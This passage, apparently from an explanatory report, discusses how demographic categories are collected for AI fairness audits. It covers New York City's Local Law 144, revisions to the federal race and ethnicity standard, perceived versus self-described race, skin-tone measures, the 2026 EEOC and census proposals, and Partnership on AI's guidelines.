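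New York City's Local Law 144 uses the same categories. An employer may use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each of the seven groups and each of the 14 combinations of the two. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

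The city sets no minimum ratio. A popular benchmark is the 80 percent rule from federal hiring guidelines, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. McCullough and Villeneuve point out in *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines* that this rule can miss harm to small groups. If a tool advances 300 of 1,000 White applicants and five of 20 Native American applicants, the ratio is 0.83 and the tool passes. If it advanced one fewer Native American applicant, the ratio would be 0.67. The auditor could also leave out the Native American applicants because they make up just under 2% of this pool.

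These rules govern what an employer reports, so the employer can still offer applicants an open field and use only the ticked boxes for the official figures. Official lists can also change. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), the EEOC added a Middle Eastern or North African option to the EEO-1 in 2024 and withdrew the option of reporting non-binary employees in 2025. The firm also says that federal contractors with 50 to 99 workers no longer had to file, because the executive order requiring them to do so was no longer in force.

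The EEOC's vote in December 2026 to end the form creates a problem for New York City, whose law and rules define their categories by reference to it. The city may have to write out the list itself. Employers should still have to keep their other federal demographic records. DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, explained in July that the hiring guidelines have their own record-keeping requirements for demographic data, which the proposal did not change.

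### Comparisons that need the same boxes

To tell whether a system has improved since last year, an auditor needs each group to contain the same kinds of people in both years. The 2024 revision of the federal race and ethnicity standard shows how much changing the list can alter who falls into each group.

Under the 1997 version of the US federal standard for race and ethnicity data, forms had one question on whether a person was Hispanic, followed by a second listing five races. The 2024 version has one question with seven options (the five races, Hispanic or Latino, and Middle Eastern or North African), and people may select as many as they like. By default, agencies must also collect more detail within each option. The standard form has boxes for large groups such as Chinese and Filipino, and a write-in line for the rest. The government's preferred design therefore combines a fixed list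 with short open fields.

Suppose an audit under the old list covers 1,000 White people, 50 of them Middle Eastern. The system fails for 11% of those 50 and 3% of the others, which gives 3.4% for the category. Under a new list that counts Middle Eastern people separately, the White rate falls to 3%, although the system has not changed. The auditor can restore the old category by combining the two groups. Merging the separate questions about Hispanic origin and race is harder to undo. A woman who used to answer "Hispanic" and then "White" may now tick only "Hispanic", and her new record does not show what she would have ticked before. Statisticians ask some people both versions to estimate how answers under one translate into the other.

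The change is far from complete. Agencies originally had five years to adopt the new standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that the Office of Management and Budget has repeatedly postponed the deadlines for agencies' plans, and that agencies have begun to back away from adopting the standard. For some years, then, an auditor may find one federal source using the 1997 list and another using the 2024 list.

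Two sources most need matching category lists when a count from one is divided by a population from the other. The same article gives the example of heart disease, which killed about 85,000 Black and 520,000 White Americans in 2023. The raw counts make it look like a much larger problem for White people, but the death rate is 21% higher among Black people. Calculating those rates requires a census that classifies people as Black or White in roughly the way death certificates do.

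A comparison needs more than stable category names. Khan and Fu's classifiers disagreed about who was White even though the datasets used the same word. Free text helps here if someone keeps it, because a researcher can recode "Lebanese" under the old list or the new one, but everyone making the comparison has to use the same codebook.

### When other people's perception is the right label

Self-description may simply be the wrong variable for an audit of discrimination, because people who discriminate act on what they perceive.

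Suppose a home-rental site has 1,000 guests, 100 of whom look Black to hosts. Hosts reject 20% of those 100 and 10% of everyone else, a gap of ten points. Of the 100, 80 describe themselves as Black and 20 write "Dominican", which the auditor codes as Hispanic. Another 20 guests describe themselves as Black but do not look Black to hosts. An audit by self-description finds 18 rejections among 100 Black guests (18%) and 92 among the other 900 (10.2%), which understates the gap by more than two points. Improving the form would not correct this, because no guest gave a wrong answer.

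American law handles this mismatch poorly. Grilo (2026) reviewed how well federal and state antidiscrimination laws protect multiracial people. Of the federal laws reviewed, only those on hate crimes mentioned "perceived" or "multiracial" in their wording or guidance. Most states did not protect perceived race outside hate-crime law either. Grilo also classified the discrimination in court cases as congruent, partly congruent or incongruent with the person's identity. The incongruent cases, presumably those where people faced discrimination as members of a race they don't claim, were the least likely to succeed.

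Grilo suggests that naming perceived race as a protected class might help such claims. That is plausible, but the pattern doesn't show that the law's wording caused the losses, since these cases may also have had weaker evidence. Grilo motivates the study with the 276% rise in the multiracial population, which Starr and Pao attribute mostly to the Census Bureau's coding, but the legal problem exists whatever the true figure is. The groups a statute names can differ from the groups people react to, so one demographic field may not give an auditor both.

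Which label to use depends on what information the person or system making the decision has. A host sees a photograph and a first name, while a program that reads CVs has names, schools and clubs, so an audit of the program might vary the names on otherwise identical CVs. For photographs, annotators who resemble the people making the decisions can assign the labels. The resemblance matters because workers in Ohio may not see race the way hosts in São Paulo do. It also helps to record how the annotators split, because a person whom three out of five hosts would see as Black faces a different risk from someone whom all five would.

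Annotators cannot replace self-reports when the system's output is a claim about identity. If a program calls a trans man "she", only his own account shows that it made a mistake. Researchers also need self-reports to find out whether a service works for people whose needs strangers don't notice, such as a Deaf grandmother whose questions a chatbot may handle badly.

For cameras and optical sensors, race is often a poor substitute for the physical cause. A pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, is affected by pigment, and people of every race vary in pigment. Auditors have two common ways to record it. One is to match skin to a chart, such as the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to predict how skin reacts to sunlight, or the ten-shade Monk scale. The other is to calculate the individual typology angle from two measured colour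 values:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*) × 180 ÷ π

The individual typology angle measures skin tone using L*, which is lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and b*, which runs from blue to yellow. Skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 15 has an angle of 45°, which counts as "light" on the usual cut-offs. If a dim photograph lowers L* to 55 and leaves b* unchanged, the angle falls to about 18°, which counts as "tan". An instrument held against the skin avoids the lighting problem, but most image datasets have only photographs. Judging skin tone by eye may not solve the problem either. In Sony's checks on FHIBE, agreement on skin tone was only about 0.5.

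Skin tone is the better label for testing whether a sensor fails on darker skin, but it does not help determine whether a lender treats people worse because of their surnames.

### The 2026 proposals to stop counting

Fixed lists have also faced a different kind of opposition from the EEOC, which voted 2-1 on 21 July 2026 to propose ending the EEO-1 and five related reports. The public sent in 2,856 comments, according to Kendi's *The Regime's Plan to Make America 1963 Again* (2026). The commission adopted the repeal on 8 December, again by 2-1.

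As Greene reported, the EEOC argued that it does not need the data to enforce the law and that the burden on employers and the commission outweighs the benefits. It also argued that the figures encourage employers to favour some races to correct an imbalance. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, told NPR that some companies had rewarded managers for meeting diversity targets, and has said that the reports raise constitutional concerns. Lucas points out that investigators can still demand the data from a particular employer.

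Critics reply that investigators first have to know which employer to ask. Karla Gilbride, a former EEOC general counsel, told Hsu that enforcement would be slower and more laborious without the reports. Kendi compares the annual reports to cancer screening, which finds disease in people who had no reason to suspect it. Kalpana Kotagal, the dissenting commissioner, said, "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove". Civil rights organisations made a similar case in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Comment on EEO Data Collection Proposed Rule* (2026).

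The critics have a stronger case on screening. A power to demand records is useful after a complaint, but a regulator can't use it to find which of thousands of employers stands out. The worry about misuse is more serious, since a manager who hires by race to hit a target may be breaking the law. But Lucas's own suggestion, that only a company's lawyers and personnel staff should know these figures, would address much of that worry while still letting the regulator see them.

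A census rule proposed on 10 September goes further. It would bar questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census and every later one, as Grossi (2026) explains in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an earlier draft gave the purpose as "to protect from any distortions created from the inclusion of personal questions". The comment period ran until 13 October (Randall, 2026, *Weekly Racial Justice Update*), and the rule was still a proposal in mid-November.

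If the census stopped asking about race, the American Community Survey, which covers a sample of households each year, could still ask. But this survey and most others use the census as the benchmark for making their samples representative. Fairness auditors would also be affected, because BISG, the method that guesses race from surname and address, takes its probabilities from census data. Lenders would have to rely on increasingly outdated 2020 figures or on the much smaller American Community Survey.

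Grossi was reporting on a commentary by the sociologist Paul Starr. Starr and Christina Pao had earlier argued that the 2020 census exaggerated the multiracial boom, but he wants the government to keep asking about race. "Suppressing data about race will not suppress racism itself," he writes. His example is Anne Case and Angus Deaton's research on rising deaths among White adults without a college education. Without data on race, he thinks, many people would have assumed that the dead were mostly from minorities. He also finds the administration inconsistent, because it is requiring colleges to report the race and sex of their applicants.

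Starr thinks the administration may be able to drop the race question legally, because a Supreme Court decision in April 2026 narrowed the use of race in drawing election districts. The new Democratic Congress could try to reverse the changes, but he is not sure it would make this a priority.

### From "these categories are bad" to "stop measuring"

Part of the government's case resembles criticisms in the fairness literature. Before the July vote, Lucas said that the reporting requirement "may promote racial stereotyping at work", according to Greene. The administration also calls racial categories arbitrary, as Grossi notes, and cites the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard's admissions policy. In the majority opinion, Chief Justice John Roberts found the category "Asian" too broad and "Hispanic" arbitrary or undefined, and noted that a university's lawyer could not say how it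 classified Middle Eastern applicants. Khan and Fu made much the same complaints about the categories in face datasets.

Most fairness researchers conclude from these faults that auditors need better categories. Giving up on counting people by group makes sense only if bad measurement does more harm than none, which is occasionally true. If labelling errors depend on the outcome, an audit can show a gap in the wrong direction, and a developer who trusts it will make the system worse. More often, errors shrink the measured gap without hiding it. In the earlier example, where a fifth of each group was misclassified, the audit still found 4.8 points of the eight-point gap. Without labels, it would have found none. Auditors can check for errors that depend on the outcome by asking a sample of people how they identify.

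A category can be useful even if it is poorly drawn. A landlord who refuses to rent to "Asians" probably doesn't distinguish Hmong from Japanese applicants, so the category accurately describes how the landlord discriminates, even though it is arbitrary as a description of culture. This is why the criticism of racial categories as biology, which almost everybody in this debate accepts, doesn't weaken the case for counting people by race.

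Replacing checkboxes with an optional blank box can give an organisation an excuse not to publish gaps between groups. The organisation can say that it respects how people see themselves, and then report nothing because the answers are too varied and the groups too small. An open field paired with a countable list doesn't provide that excuse.

### Partnership on AI's guidelines

McCullough and Villeneuve wrote their guidelines for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups. The guidelines are for organisations that collect demographic data to test an AI system for bias, and their first principle is a right to self-identification. They place methods on a scale that runs from inference from names or photographs, through multiple choice, to write-in answers.

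McCullough and Villeneuve acknowledge that methods that let people say more about themselves take more time and money and can produce datasets too small for some analyses. Inferring demographics is cheaper, works on data a company already has and can cover more people. They still urge organisations to let people "self-describe or self-select", so letting people choose from a list satisfies their recommendation. They object to lists drawn up without the people being described. They want organisations to work with those people on the categories, check with them afterwards that the recorded answers still fit, and keep no more data than necessary.

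The other principles apply whatever the format. Organisations should agree with the people affected on what counts as unfair, since a company may be satisfied with equal accuracy while users want a system that benefits them. Consent should be opt-in and time-limited, and organisations should warn people at the start that withdrawing may not undo everything. Analysis should concentrate on the groups most at risk rather than on whether the system works for most users. The guidelines set a minimum and a higher standard for each stage of a project. At the planning stage, the minimum is to read about affected communities, and the higher standard is to involve them in choosing the demographic questions and give them a way to contest whether the system should exist.

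These recommendations come from discussion and expert review. McCullough and Villeneuve report no trial comparing one form with another, and they limit their advice to systems that stay fixed after release. Many current products keep changing, so an organisation would have to repeat the audit, and perhaps the request for consent, more often than the guidelines provide for.

### Matching the question to the purpose

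| Purpose | Main label | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | The required list, answered by the person | An open field that doesn't affect the official count |
| Searching for unknown gaps | A detailed list allowing several choices, with an open field | Extra recruitment from small groups |
| Testing systems that react to appearance | Skin tone, or the perceptions of several annotators | Self-reported gender if the system guesses gender |
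| Describing who took part | An open field, or a list with one | Coded totals for publication |

An open field is most useful for finding unknown gaps, but this is also where false findings due to chance are the biggest problem. Suppose an auditor finds 40 terms that enough people wrote to be worth testing, and the system works equally well for all of these groups. At the usual 5% threshold, about two will seem to show a gap. If the auditor retests only those terms on a new sample, the expected number of false gaps falls to 0.1. The open answers supply the groups to test, but the second sample needs a checkbox for each group so that everyone gets the same question.

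Describing participants is easier than auditing a model because nobody has to calculate an error rate for each group. A group of one is too small for a reliable error rate, but in a description of participants it only poses a privacy problem, which researchers can remove by publishing totals.

Many organisations have several of these purposes at once. An employer in New York may need ratios for the seven official groups and also want to know whether its hiring tool fails Hmong applicants. One question can collect both. This version uses the categories of the 2024 federal standard, and an organisation outside the United States would need a different list:

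A fixed list is the better choice for counting people by group, and a form can pair it with an optional written answer. For example, a form might ask for a person's race or ethnicity and let them tick every box that applies. There would be one box for each of the standard's seven categories, plus "None of these fits me" and "I prefer not to answer." People can also describe their race or ethnicity in their own words if they wish. The form tells them that they will be counted only in the groups they tick, and that their written answers will be used to find groups the list misses and will not be published.

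With tick boxes, the auditor gets an answer even from people who would not have mentioned race unprompted, like most pupils in the maths-tutor study. Everyone can also use the open field, so a person who ticks "Asian" can add "Hmong" and count in both groups. No box says "other", as Andrews and colleagues advise. The field has no example answers beside it because the Canadian census showed how strongly examples influence people's answers, although the boxes above it will also influence them somewhat.

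An employer can use a published rule to convert these answers into the old official categories. Anyone who ticks "Hispanic or Latino" is counted in that category, and people who tick only "Middle Eastern or North African" are counted as White. The rule is no fairer to this second group than the old form was, but it applies only to the official report, and their own answers remain in the data.

Promising to count people only in the categories they tick prevents the census problem, in which someone who ticked "Black" and wrote "British" was counted as multiracial. But it also keeps a person who ticks "None of these fits me" and writes "Hmong" out of the Asian group, where a coder would have put them. New York's rules already allow for this, since an employer's published summary must give the number of people whose category is unknown.
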